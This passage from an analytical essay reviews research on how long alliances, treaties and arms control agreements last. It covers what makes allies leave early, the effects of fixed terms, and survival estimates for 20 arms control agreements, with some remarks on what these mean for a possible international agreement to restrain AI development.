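Alliances that ended in fulfilment lasted about a year less, on average, than those that ended in violation. An alliance counts as fulfilled only if it reaches its scheduled end, and a shorter term leaves less time for a violation. With a 2.7 percent yearly risk of violation, an alliance has an 87 percent chance of completing a five-year term without one, but only a 44 percent chance of completing a thirty-year term. Short terms will therefore be overrepresented among fulfilled alliances even if allies with long terms are just as likely to keep their commitments in any given year.

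Some earlier researchers treated duration as a sign of reliability. Kurt Gaubatz, for example, argued in 1996 that democracies keep their commitments better, and supported this by showing that their alliances last longer. Leeds and Savun object that an alliance's duration is an imprecise measure of whether its members violated it. In their sample, broken alliances lasted longer on average than fulfilled ones.

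Their categories also do not correspond exactly to success and failure. The fulfilled alliances include some in which an ally had lost interest but waited for the term to run out before leaving. In 39 of the 75 renegotiations, the new agreement contained weaker obligations than the old one.

### What makes allies leave early

Leeds and Savun assumed that governments sign only alliances they expect to benefit from, so if a government wants to leave, something must have changed since it signed. They compared each alliance's circumstances in every year with those at signing, and used Cox models to relate the changes to early termination, which they defined as violation or renegotiation.

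Four changes were associated with a higher hazard of early termination. The hazard was 88 percent higher if either member's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than 10 percent since signing. A state that has grown stronger needs its ally less, and one that has grown weaker is less useful to its ally. The hazard was 53 percent higher if either member's domestic political institutions had changed substantially, and 62 percent higher if the outside threat to either member had fallen by more than 30 percent. It was 226 percent higher in years when a member formed a new alliance with an outside state.

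The coefficients convert to the following hazard ratios. Leeds and Savun found no statistically significant effect for the figures in parentheses, even at the 10 percent level.

| Feature | Violation or renegotiation | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in a member's power | 1.9 | 2.5 | (1.3) |
| Change in political institutions | 1.5 | 1.8 | (1.2) |
| Reduced outside threat | 1.6 | (1.4) | 1.7 |
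| New outside alliance | 3.3 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
| Each democratic member | 0.56 | 0.46 | (0.88) |
| One major and one minor power | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Non-military cooperation in the treaty | 0.68 | 0.38 | (1.5) |
| Ratification required | (0.67) | (0.80) | 0.40 |
| Stated duration | (1.4) | (0.97) | 2.7 |
| Each step up in peacetime military coordination | 1.7 | 2.0 | (1.2) |

Because the model multiplies these effects, an alliance that had been through both a shift in power and a change of institutions would have about 2.9 times the hazard of early termination of one that had been through neither. Both changes mainly raise the risk of violation. Leeds and Savun had expected the same pressures to lead to renegotiation as well, reasoning that a government that can credibly threaten to leave can demand better terms, but most of the factors that predicted violation predicted renegotiation poorly.

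They doubt their largest estimate, 226 percent. Some governments look for a new ally because they have already decided to drop the old one, so the figure probably reflects that decision as well as the effect of having an alternative. For a fall in threat, they tried thresholds from 10 to 50 percent. The estimate always had the same sign, but it was statistically significant only at some thresholds. The result for power held at every threshold from 5 to 30 percent.

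All these figures come from the 2006 manuscript. In the abstract of the published version, *Terminating Alliances* (2007), Leeds and Savun give shifts in power, domestic institutional change and new outside alliances as examples of what leads states to abrogate alliances. Reduced threat is not among the examples, which fits the weak results for it in the earlier tables. The study therefore adds little to the evidence that security bodies end when the threat they were formed to meet recedes.

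### The partners and their governments

Alliances between a major and a minor power were 59 percent less likely to be violated at any given time than alliances between states of similar rank. This may be because, as James Morrow suggested in 1991, the stronger state provides protection and receives something else in return, such as support on other issues, so neither can easily replace what it gets from the other. An agreement between two great powers would not have this advantage.

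Alliances with more democratic members were also violated less often. Leeds and Savun report that the hazard of violation was 55 percent lower for alliances with two democratic members than for alliances with none. But their variable counts zero, one or two democracies, and the coefficient gives a 55 percent reduction for each, which would be about 79 percent for two. Only 7 percent of the alliances had two democratic members, so the larger figure relies on the model's assumption that a second democracy has the same proportional effect as the first.

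A change of leader is a warning sign for an alliance mainly when it brings a new set of backers to power in a nondemocratic state. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examined bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. It found that nondemocratic states were more likely to abrogate an alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader drew support from different groups in society than the previous leader had. In democracies, which change leaders often, such changes had no effect on early termination.

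Other researchers dispute that democracies are more reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, argue that states write formal alliances when an informal understanding would not be believed. On this view, long-lived alliances among democracies are evidence that democracies need formal commitments more than other states do. Gartzke and Gleditsch examined whether allies intervened in wars, instead of how long alliances lasted, and found democracies less reliable. Nieman and Gibler, in a blog post, propose that democracies look dependable because they tend to have peaceful surroundings, where nobody calls on their commitments. Leeds and Savun controlled for a fall in outside threat but not for its level, so their result is open to this objection. The finding about new leaders is harder to explain this way, because it concerns what happens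 after a particular event within each type of state.

### What the text of the treaty changes

Nearly half of the alliances included promises outside military affairs, such as economic cooperation, territorial settlements or guarantees for minorities. At any given time, these alliances had a 62 percent lower risk of being violated than purely military ones. A government that breaks the military promise puts the other benefits at risk too. But friendlier governments may be more willing to cooperate on several subjects, and Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a clause from the reasons for including it.

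A stated duration was associated with a 168 percent higher hazard of renegotiation and almost no difference in the hazard of violation. One would expect this if governments that are unsure of an agreement's future value set an end date so that they can revise it. The renegotiation estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error implies a 95 percent interval from a 2 percent increase to a sevenfold one. Leeds and Savun counted treaties that specified conditions for ending the alliance as well as those with a term limit, so the variable covers slightly more than fixed terms. Seventy percent of the sample had one or the other.

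About three-quarters of the alliances Leeds and Savun studied were treaties that required ratification, and the rest were executive agreements or exchanges of diplomatic notes. They expected ratified treaties to be harder to break, but found no significant difference in violations. The confidence interval for the effect runs from a 57 percent reduction to a 48 percent increase, so ratification could still reduce violations substantially. Renegotiation was 60 percent less likely under ratified treaties, though this result is only weakly significant, so ratification may make an agreement harder to amend without making it much harder to abandon.

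Leeds and Savun found that alliances with more military institutionalization, such as integrated commands, joint bases and coordinated defence policy, were more likely to be violated. Each step up on a three-level scale of peacetime coordination went with about double the hazard of violation. They had expected these investments to bind allies together, and they have no clear explanation for the result. They suggest that some ambitious alliances collapse in disputes over the coordination itself before it is fully in place, as happened to a 1980 agreement between Syria and Libya that aimed at complete military integration. Governments may also write more coordination into an alliance when they already distrust each other.

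Another possible explanation is Downs and colleagues' argument about depth. Merging commands requires more change from an alliance's members than consulting in a crisis, so members who have agreed to merge commands have more to gain by breaking the alliance. If this is the reason, inspection and joint management would be safest where the parties want them for their own sake, and elsewhere would add to the strain on an agreement.

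The same provisions look more useful when judged by how long allies stay at peace with each other. Long, Nordstrom and Baek (2007), in *Allying for Peace*, measured how long every pair of allied states from 1815 to 2001 went without military conflict with each other. Military institutionalization lengthened the peace, as did promises of nonaggression and of peaceful dispute settlement. They reason that allies who work together learn about each other's military capabilities, which makes them less likely to make the miscalculations that lead to war. A close military relationship can apparently produce both more broken provisions and less fighting between the partners. Alliances that created permanent organizations, however, had shorter periods of peace, even when the organization's purpose was to arbitrate disagreements.

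Some alliances, like many arms control agreements, are between rivals. Long and colleagues cite Patricia Weitsman's work on "tethering" alliances, which states form to conciliate an adversary. For example, one aim of the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria and Italy was to manage the rivalry between Austria and Italy. Weitsman judged tethering successful in two of the three cases she studied from before the First World War.

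### Do alliances become safer with age?

The risk that an international organization will end falls after its first few decades. Bennett (1997), in *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984*, found the opposite for alliances. He studied 207 alliances and compared four explanations of how long they last. In the first, states ally to pool their strength against a threat. In the second, larger and smaller states trade security for autonomy. The third focuses on domestic politics. In the fourth, an alliance becomes an institution that its members grow used to and want to keep.

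Bennett's results supported key parts of the second and third explanations and gave the first mixed support. They went against the fourth, because alliances appeared more likely to dissolve the longer they had lasted.

Bennett's study and Leeds and Savun's disagree on several points. According to Leeds and Savun, Bennett found no significant relationship between changes of regime and the end of an alliance, and no support for Morrow's claim that unequal alliances last longer. The studies' different designs could explain the disagreement. Bennett divided each alliance's life into five-year periods, looked for changes within each period, and did not separate violation from other endings, while Leeds and Savun counted all the change that had accumulated since signing.

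Accumulated change could also explain why the hazard rises. Two states that signed an alliance thirty years ago have had more time to grow unequal, change their institutions and acquire new enemies than two that signed last year. Without a secretariat to find new tasks, the alliance remains designed for conditions that no longer exist. Fixed terms could contribute too, since an alliance with a ten-year term cannot end on schedule before its tenth year. Neither study establishes which explanation is right. Still, we should not assume that an agreement without a strong organization behind it becomes less likely to end as it ages just because organizations do.

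### Do allies fight when their treaty requires it?

In 1977 Ethiopia went to war with Somalia, and Kenya, which had a defence pact with Ethiopia, did not take an active part. Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed the pact after the war, so Leeds and Savun treat it as having stayed in force. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, who studied whether allies keep their promises in wartime, coded it as violated. An alliance can therefore survive even after a member fails to honour it.

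Wartime violation rates are also a less apt comparison for an AI restraint agreement than peacetime ones. Allies have to do little to keep a promise of help in war until one of them is attacked, which may never happen. Parties to an AI agreement would have to limit development every day, and any of them could break the agreement at any time.

Estimates of how often alliances are honoured in war vary widely. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, traces the research to two studies from 1980. Alan Sabrosky's study found that 27 percent were honoured (a footnote in the review gives 20 percent), and Randolph Siverson and Joel King's found 23 percent. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell 2000) put the share at 74.5 percent for the years before 1945. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and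 found 50 percent for all alliances, 41 percent for those that promised defence, and 14 percent for defence alliances after 1945.

The estimate rose from about 25 to 74.5 percent because the early studies counted how often states joined their allies' wars, while Leeds, Long and Mitchell checked whether states did what their treaties required. Many treaties apply only to particular enemies or regions, and some require only neutrality or consultation, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking its commitment. The US commitment in the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, covered only communist aggression, so it did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan against India in 1971. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, Leeds (2003) again found that allies fulfilled about 75 percent of their commitments.

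Much of the drop in the later estimate comes from adding the years after 1945. Storm's review lists 59 tests of defence alliances before 1945 and 43 after. Together with Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's percentages, these counts imply that allies honoured about 61 percent of defence commitments before 1945. This is lower than Leeds, Long and Mitchell's 74.5 percent, but they also counted easier promises, such as staying neutral.

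The postwar figure depends heavily on how one counts. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann treated each alliance that a war activated as a separate case, so a single war could produce several violations. Of the 44 cases from 1945 to 2003 that Storm reproduces, 13 come from the wars between Israel and its neighbours in 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. The Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 and the Football War of 1969 between Honduras and El Salvador account for three violations each. Honduras and El Salvador belonged to the same alliances, so their partners could not have defended one without fighting the other. Only six of the 44 commitments count as honoured, so reclassifying even a few would change the percentage noticeably. Storm notes that under a newer version of the war data, one violation in the Korean War would count as honoured instead.

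Researchers also have to choose what counts as help. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann required an ally to take part in the war, which meant contributing at least 1,000 troops or suffering at least 100 battle deaths. In August 1958 China began shelling the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. The United States supplied Taiwan with howitzers and air-to-air missiles, escorted its supply boats and drew up plans for its defence that included nuclear strikes. Taiwan kept the islands. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann coded the alliance as violated, although the treaty required each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

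Even if every case were coded correctly, the sample would be biased, because potential attackers choose which alliances to test. Long's *A Winning Proposition?* reviews Alastair Smith's argument that attackers pick the alliances they expect to fail, so the observed failure rate overstates the true one. Storm calculates that wars tested 53 percent of defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19 percent of those active afterwards. NATO does not appear in the postwar cases. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the dataset covers only wars between states.

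*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) gives the most recent estimate, that allies fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances activated by war over two hundred years. It too finds lower reliability after 1945, particularly in multilateral alliances. But the low multilateral figure comes from a few closely related cases, and the paper leaves open whether alliances themselves have changed.

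## How long do ordinary treaties stay in force, and what does a fixed term do?

Alliances and international organizations account for a small share of the agreements governments sign. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) counts 500 agreements that entered into force in 2013 and puts the total of agreements and amendments in force at nearly 200,000. Researchers can trace how long U.S. agreements last through *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of the agreements it considers binding.

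American law distinguishes treaties, which need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, from executive agreements, which do not, although international law counts both as treaties. The president usually makes executive agreements under authority that Congress has already granted by statute. Congress occasionally approves one after it has been negotiated, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement, and earlier studies found that 5 to 6 percent rested on the president's own powers alone. Executive agreements are so much easier to conclude that some lawyers want to abandon the Senate route. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Nyarko asked whether Senate-approved treaties last longer than executive agreements.

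### The American record

Nyarko followed 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, about 5 percent of which were Senate-approved treaties. He counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the State Department's annual list, so the end dates are slightly rough. For example, START I, a nuclear arms treaty, expired in December 2009 but still appeared in the 2010 edition.

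By the end of the study, 20 percent of the agreements had left the list. Those agreements had lasted 7.3 years on average, but that average excludes the 80 percent still in force. Across all the agreements, Nyarko observed an average of 15.3 years in force. That works out to about 1,600 endings in roughly 122,000 agreement-years, or 1.3 percent a year, which is close to the 1.1 percent for international organizations and far below the 7 percent for alliances.

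He then compared the two kinds of agreement using a Cox model, controlling for the president who signed, the partner country, the subject (197 categories, grouped into 38) and the president's support in the Senate. In every version, Senate-approved treaties ended at a significantly lower rate, roughly 70 percent lower. The list does not show which executive agreements presidents made on their own authority, so he also dropped up to a tenth of the executive agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and a substantial gap remained.

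Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 15 percent chance of ending by 2012 if it was a Senate-approved treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. He seems to have mistaken cumulative hazards for probabilities. Elsewhere he gives 14 and 40 percent, which are almost exactly the chances of ending that follow from cumulative hazards of 0.15 and 0.5 under the formula S(t) = exp(−H(t)). If so, about two in five of the executive agreements would have ended within thirty years, rather than half.

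| | Senate-approved treaty | Executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard, 1982–2012 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Chance of ending by 2012 | 14% | 39% |
| Average hazard per year | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Hazard per year if 15% and 50% were the true chances | 0.5% | 2.3% |

At a constant rate of 1.7 percent a year, half of the executive agreements would end within about 42 years. At 0.5 percent a year it would take about 140 years, but that figure is an extrapolation, because the study covers only thirty years.

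The figures in the table are a model's predictions for what Nyarko treats as a typical agreement, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan. Only 1 percent of defence agreements were Senate-approved treaties, so his estimate for such treaties relies on the assumption that Senate approval has the same proportional effect in defence as in fields where it is common, such as extradition, where the Senate approved 94 percent of agreements.

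Nyarko's preferred explanation comes from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Winning over two-thirds of the Senate takes a lot of political effort, so presidents will do it only when they mean to keep the promise. If this is right, the gap between the two kinds of agreement should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate. It was only slightly wider, with Senate-approved treaties having a 73 percent lower hazard when support was weak and a 69 percent lower hazard when it was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary, partly because every president in the period needed votes from the other party to reach two-thirds.

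### Agreements that were meant to end

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko left out how long the parties intended an agreement to last, which is the most important influence on its lifespan. When a five-year agreement expires on schedule, the parties have done what they promised, but Nyarko's method counts the expiry as the agreement's death.

Her examples include the agreements under which the United States sold surplus farm produce to developing countries. It made four with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967. The first covered cotton, dairy products, tobacco and inedible tallow. Some later ones dropped tobacco and tallow, the total value rose and fell, and the conditions became more precise. The trade continued even though each agreement was short-lived. These four predate the period Nyarko studied, but according to Koremenos, agreements of this type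 make up a nontrivial share of the executive agreements in his study.

If each agreement in a series runs for n years, and the parties replace it with probability r each time it expires, the cooperation lasts n/(1 − r) years on average. Five-year agreements with an 80 percent chance of replacement therefore produce an average of 25 years of cooperation. A dataset that counts each agreement separately would record those 25 years as five agreements that lasted five years each.

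Koremenos also examined 76 agreements involving the United States and found that the executive agreements were significantly more likely to have a fixed term than the Senate-approved treaties. Fixed terms could therefore explain at least part of the gap Nyarko found. Koremenos did not add fixed terms to Nyarko's model, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after accounting for them.

Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the State Department's list does not explain why an agreement disappeared. The United States may have withdrawn, the other party may have left, or both sides may have agreed on something better. Only an American withdrawal is evidence about American reliability. The list can also make agreements look too reliable, because it may still include some that a party has violated or that have become irrelevant. Swaine calls the irrelevant ones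 "zombie pacts", much as Gray calls some organizations zombies.

He also doubts that presidents choose the Senate route to prove their commitment. American senators insisted on it for SALT II and the 2002 Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. If senators insist on it mainly for agreements with large and lasting consequences, those agreements might have lasted longer whatever legal form they took.

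Both criticisms appeared in a symposium on Nyarko's article. *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"* (Cohen 2019) describes three responses but no reply by Nyarko. He had anticipated part of the objection. According to Swaine, Nyarko argues that governments may set an early expiry date because they doubt that a commitment is reliable, so expiry is some evidence of weakness. Swaine answers that nobody knows how often this is the reason. Nyarko also acknowledges that presidents may use the Senate route for agreements they intend to last and executive agreements for short-term ones. If they do, his results partly measure how long the parties planned for their agreements to last.

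Cohen points to the article's further finding that executive agreements Congress approved after their negotiation may last about as long as Senate-approved treaties. The executive agreements that end early tend to be those made under advance authority. Presidents can renegotiate those without going back to Congress, which makes them convenient for agreements that need regular updating. Consistent with this, Leeds and Savun found that ratified alliances were renegotiated less often but not clearly violated less often. Senate approval therefore deserves much less weight in predicting whether a government will keep its word than a 70 percent lower hazard of ending suggests.

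### Why a short promise can be more credible than a permanent one

Fixed terms are common well beyond the United States. Koremenos randomly sampled 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half have a fixed term. In her book, Koremenos reports that the share is over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. A treaty with no stated term normally continues indefinitely, so the parties to fixed-term agreements chose to limit them.

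She attributes the choice to uncertainty about the future. Her coders rated uncertainty as high if later events could substantially change how the gains were divided, or if nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. They gave 60 percent of the sample this rating. A separate team coded the treaties' provisions, so that knowing whether an agreement had a fixed term could not influence the uncertainty rating.

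Governments negotiate terms that suit the conditions they foresee, but prices, technology or the balance of power may later shift so that one party loses more from the agreement than it gains. If the agreement is permanent, that party expects to lose every year, and it may do better by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. The other parties can foresee this when they negotiate, so they put little trust in the promise or refuse to sign. A fixed term limits the loss. The disappointed party can wait until the agreement expires and then ask for better terms, which makes its promise to comply until then easier to believe. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) describes the fixed term as a form of insurance, which states use more when they face greater uncertainty or are more averse to risk, and less when it is harder to arrange.

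Suppose a government would lose 10 units through retaliation and damage to its reputation if it broke an agreement, and a permanent shock makes it lose 2 units for each year it complies. If the agreement has no end date, after five years the losses from complying will exceed the loss from breaking it, so the government has a reason to leave now. Under a seven-year term, if the shock comes at the start of the fourth year, the government would lose 8 units by complying for the remaining four years, so it does better to stay. If the shock comes at the start of the first year, it would lose 14 units by complying, so it does better to leave. Under a four-year term, it would lose at most 8 units by complying, so it would stay whenever the shock came.

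By the same arithmetic, the theory stops working when a government loses more than 10 units by complying for a single year, because it will then break an agreement that lasts only one year. A government that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI could be in this position.

Koremenos reports that statistical tests strongly support her hypothesis, but the tests show only that states write fixed terms into agreements when uncertainty is high. Testing whether these terms make cooperation last longer would require data on what happened to the agreements afterwards. Alliances with a stated duration were violated at about the same rate as others, so the alliance data give no sign of such a benefit.

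There is better evidence that fixed terms make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) used a random sample of agreements from several fields and found that those without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. The reasoning is that each side has more to gain by holding out for a better deal when the deal will last a long time. Faster negotiation would help governments trying to restrain a fast-moving technology. However, the parties have to negotiate again when a fixed-term agreement expires, and a second round as long as the first would use up all the time saved.

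Fixed terms may also let governments promise more. Koremenos compares the fixed-term coffee agreements, which required the United States to support a cartel, with the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date but in her view required little change in American behaviour. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument about shallow treaties.

### Coffee, 1962 to 1989

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 set export quotas to raise and stabilize the price of coffee, and importing countries agreed to enforce them. Each exporter's quota also determined how much its vote counted. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant position, while many African countries were rapidly expanding production and wanted quotas that could change. *Can Cooperation Survive Changes in Bargaining Power?* (Koremenos 2002) uses the case to develop a theory of how duration and renegotiation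 provisions can accommodate shifts in bargaining power.

The 1962 agreement had a limited term and provided for renegotiation. Brazil could accept it because it kept a large share for the time being, and the African producers because they would soon have a chance to claim more. The members redistributed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Between the first agreement and the last, Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent of exports under quota. A permanent division of the market probably could not have survived a change of that size.

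The fixed term also helped to bring in the United States, which joined for political reasons. It feared that unstable coffee prices would ruin its Latin American neighbours and weaken its position in the Cold War. Koremenos thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused to join an agreement of indefinite duration, because the quotas went against its free-market principles.

From 1962 until their quota system lapsed in 1989, coffee-trading countries cooperated under four successive treaties, which lasted less than seven years on average. A dataset that counted each treaty separately would show four short-lived agreements, while one that tracked the cooperation would show a single arrangement lasting 27 years. The second description is more accurate, but it slightly overstates the cooperation because members did not apply the quotas for much of the 1970s.

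Researchers disagree about whether the agreements' end was a success. Koremenos compares them to treatment for a broken limb, which stops once the limb has healed. In this account, the agreements were no longer needed because prices had risen and stabilized, Latin American economies had diversified, and the United States had won the Cold War. The Cold War explanation fits the timing poorly, since the Soviet Union did not dissolve until 1991.

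The exporters probably would not have said their problem was solved when the International Coffee Agreement lapsed. Igami (2015), in *Market Power in International Commodity Trade*, estimates that the agreement had raised the price of coffee 75 percent above the competitive level, transferring about $12 billion a year from consumers to exporters. Its lapse accounts for four-fifths of the subsequent fall in prices. Pichop and Kemegue (2005), in *International Coffee Agreement*, conclude that the agreement adapted to changing conditions for years but failed because its membership was incomplete and its members wanted different things. On this account, renegotiation kept the agreement going as long as members could agree on how to divide the gains, and the fixed term let them end it easily when they could not.

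### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Koremenos also cites the negotiations over the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as support for her theory. The treaty bars all members except five recognized nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union initially proposed that it last indefinitely. Italy and West Germany, which would be giving up the option of building nuclear weapons, objected to a permanent commitment. It was unclear which other states would join, how inspections would affect civil nuclear industries, or how long American protection would last.

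Under the compromise in Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties would hold a conference twenty-five years after the treaty took effect, and a majority would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty took effect in 1970, and the conference, held in New York in April and May 1995, extended it indefinitely without a vote.

Koremenos likens an untested agreement to a product whose quality buyers can judge only by using it. By 1995 the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had twenty-five years of experience with it. More than 170 states had joined, and civil nuclear power had grown under international inspection. States that would not have accepted a permanent commitment in 1968 could now accept one knowing much better what it involved.

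The deadline also gave states without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. Alongside the extension, the conference adopted a stronger process for reviewing the treaty, a set of disarmament principles that called for completing a test ban treaty by 1996, and a resolution on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. After the extension, states without nuclear weapons could no longer use the deadline to demand more.

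Renewal was far less risky under Article X than under the coffee agreements. A majority could decide for everyone, governments did not need to ratify a new treaty, and both options in the text kept the treaty in force. For each renewal of the coffee agreements, exporters and importers had to strike a new bargain.

### When a fixed term is a risk

An indefinite treaty stays in force during a quarrel unless one of the parties acts to end or break it, but a fixed-term treaty ends if a quarrel keeps the parties from agreeing to extend it before the term runs out. Fixed-term nuclear arms treaties have the same weakness. START I, for example, expired in 2009 before its successor had taken effect.

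Negotiators cannot know what the world will look like when an agreement expires. Few people in 1980, for example, would have predicted how many more international organizations would end in the 1990s than in the 1980s. A change of government or an unrelated crisis could prevent renewal even if all the parties still benefit from the agreement. Each essential party can also try to extract concessions by threatening to let the agreement lapse, whether or not its circumstances have changed.

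Compliance may also weaken before a treaty expires. If the parties do not expect to renew an agreement with one year left, a party that cheats risks only one year of cooperation. The parties also have a reason to prepare for the period after expiry, and those preparations can make renewal harder.

A fixed term therefore prolongs cooperation only if it lowers the risk of breakdown during the term by more than it raises the risk at the end. Suppose an indefinite agreement has a 4 percent chance of breaking down each year, and a fixed term would cut this to 2 percent. The last column shows how likely renewal must be for the fixed-term agreement to have the same chance as the indefinite one of lasting past the expiry date.

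| Length of term | Indefinite agreement survives | Fixed-term agreement reaches expiry | Chance of renewal needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 years | 66% | 82% | 81% |
| 25 years | 36% | 60% | 60% |

An agreement with a short term needs very reliable renewal because it must be renewed so often. The table uses the same reduction in yearly risk for every term length, although Koremenos's theory implies that shorter terms should reduce it more. If a fixed term does not reduce the yearly risk, as the alliance data on violations suggest, any chance of failing to renew makes the agreement less durable than an indefinite one. But an indefinite agreement may not be possible if some governments will sign only for a limited period.

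Parties can make renewal more likely by starting talks well before the expiry date and agreeing that the old limits will apply until they settle on new ones. The majority rule in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which kept a minority of states from blocking the extension, is harder to copy. An AI restraint agreement might depend on only two or three parties, and outvoting one of them would not make it stay.

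## How long have arms control agreements held?

Arms control agreements are the closest precedents for an AI restraint agreement, because rival governments use them to give up capabilities they might otherwise want. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 of them since 1713. The table below covers 20 of these. To be included, an agreement had to limit weapons or military activity, take effect, be negotiated rather than imposed on a defeated enemy, and be prominent in histories of arms control.

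The last condition biases the sample. Some agreements are famous because they lasted and others because they collapsed dramatically, but the sample omits minor demilitarized zones that governments quietly kept or forgot. It also omits SALT II and START II, which American and Soviet or Russian leaders signed but which never took effect.

The formal life in the table runs until the agreement lapsed or an essential party formally left, even if the agreement still binds its remaining members on paper, as the Open Skies and Conventional Forces in Europe treaties do. The effective life ends earlier if an essential party began cheating on a large scale or openly stopped carrying out a central obligation. A plus sign marks agreements still running in December 2026.

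| Agreement | In effect | Ending or status | Formal life (years) | Effective life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush–Bagot (warships on the Great Lakes) | 1817– | In force | 209+ | 209+ |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923–1936 | Japan withdrew | 13 | 13 |
| London Naval Treaty | 1930–1936 | Expired | 6 | 6 |
| Anglo-German Naval Agreement | 1935–1939 | Germany renounced it | 4 | 4 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 1961– | In force | 65+ | 65+ |
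| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1963– | In force | 63+ | 63+ |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1967– | In force | 59+ | 59+ |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1970– | In force | 56+ | 56+ |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Expired, but observed until 1986 | 5 | 14 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | United States withdrew | 30 | 30 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | In force, despite Soviet cheating | 51+ | 0 |
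| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | United States withdrew | 31 | 20 |
| Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty | 1992–2023 | Russia suspended it in 2007, then withdrew | 31 | 15 |
| START I | 1994–2009 | Expired | 15 | 15 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997– | In force | 29+ | 29+ |
| Anti-personnel landmine ban | 1999– | In force, with five recent exits | 27+ | 27+ |
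| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 2002–2020 | United States withdrew, then Russia | 19 | 19 |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty | 2003–2011 | Replaced by New START | 8 | 8 |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Expired | 15 | 12 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | United States left | 2 | 2 |

Of the twelve agreements that ended, four expired, one was replaced, and seven ended when an essential party left. The Iran deal, a political commitment rather than a treaty, capped Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. International inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying when the United States left in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the caps in 2019, and United Nations sanctions returned in September 2025. Russia suspended the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, after a dispute over NATO's enlargement and its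 members' refusal to ratify an updated version. When Russia withdrew in 2023, the NATO members suspended the treaty too.

### A survival estimate

The agreements in the table have a median formal life of about 30 years, estimated with the Kaplan-Meier method. The second column below treats an agreement as ending when major cheating began, which affects only the Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty. The third column uses the effective lives in the table, so it also treats suspensions as endings and includes the nine years that both sides observed SALT I after it expired.

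| | Formal life | Counting major cheating | Effective life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted past 10 years | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| Lasted past 25 years | 55% | 45% | 40% |
| Lasted past 40 years | 37% | 32% | 33% |
| Median | 30 years | 19 years | 15 years |

With only 20 cases, the 95 percent interval around the first column's figure for 25 years runs from about 33 to 77 percent. Even this is too narrow, because the cases are not independent and largely reflect relations between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Both were parties to nine of the twelve agreements that ended, and five of those nine ended between 2018 and 2026.

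The estimates also depend on what counts as major cheating. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in a location the ABM Treaty prohibited. The table does not count this as the end of the treaty, because the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. The table also does not count the Chemical Weapons Convention as ending in 2018, when Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Counting both cases as endings would lower the share of agreements that lasted past 25 years from 45 to 35 percent in the second column, and the median from 19 years to 15.

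### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, has the largest gap in the table between legal and effective life. The Soviet Union helped draft it and was one of the three governments that kept the official copies. Before the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet leadership had already begun to expand its weapons programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made medicines and vaccines, while its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox weapons. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

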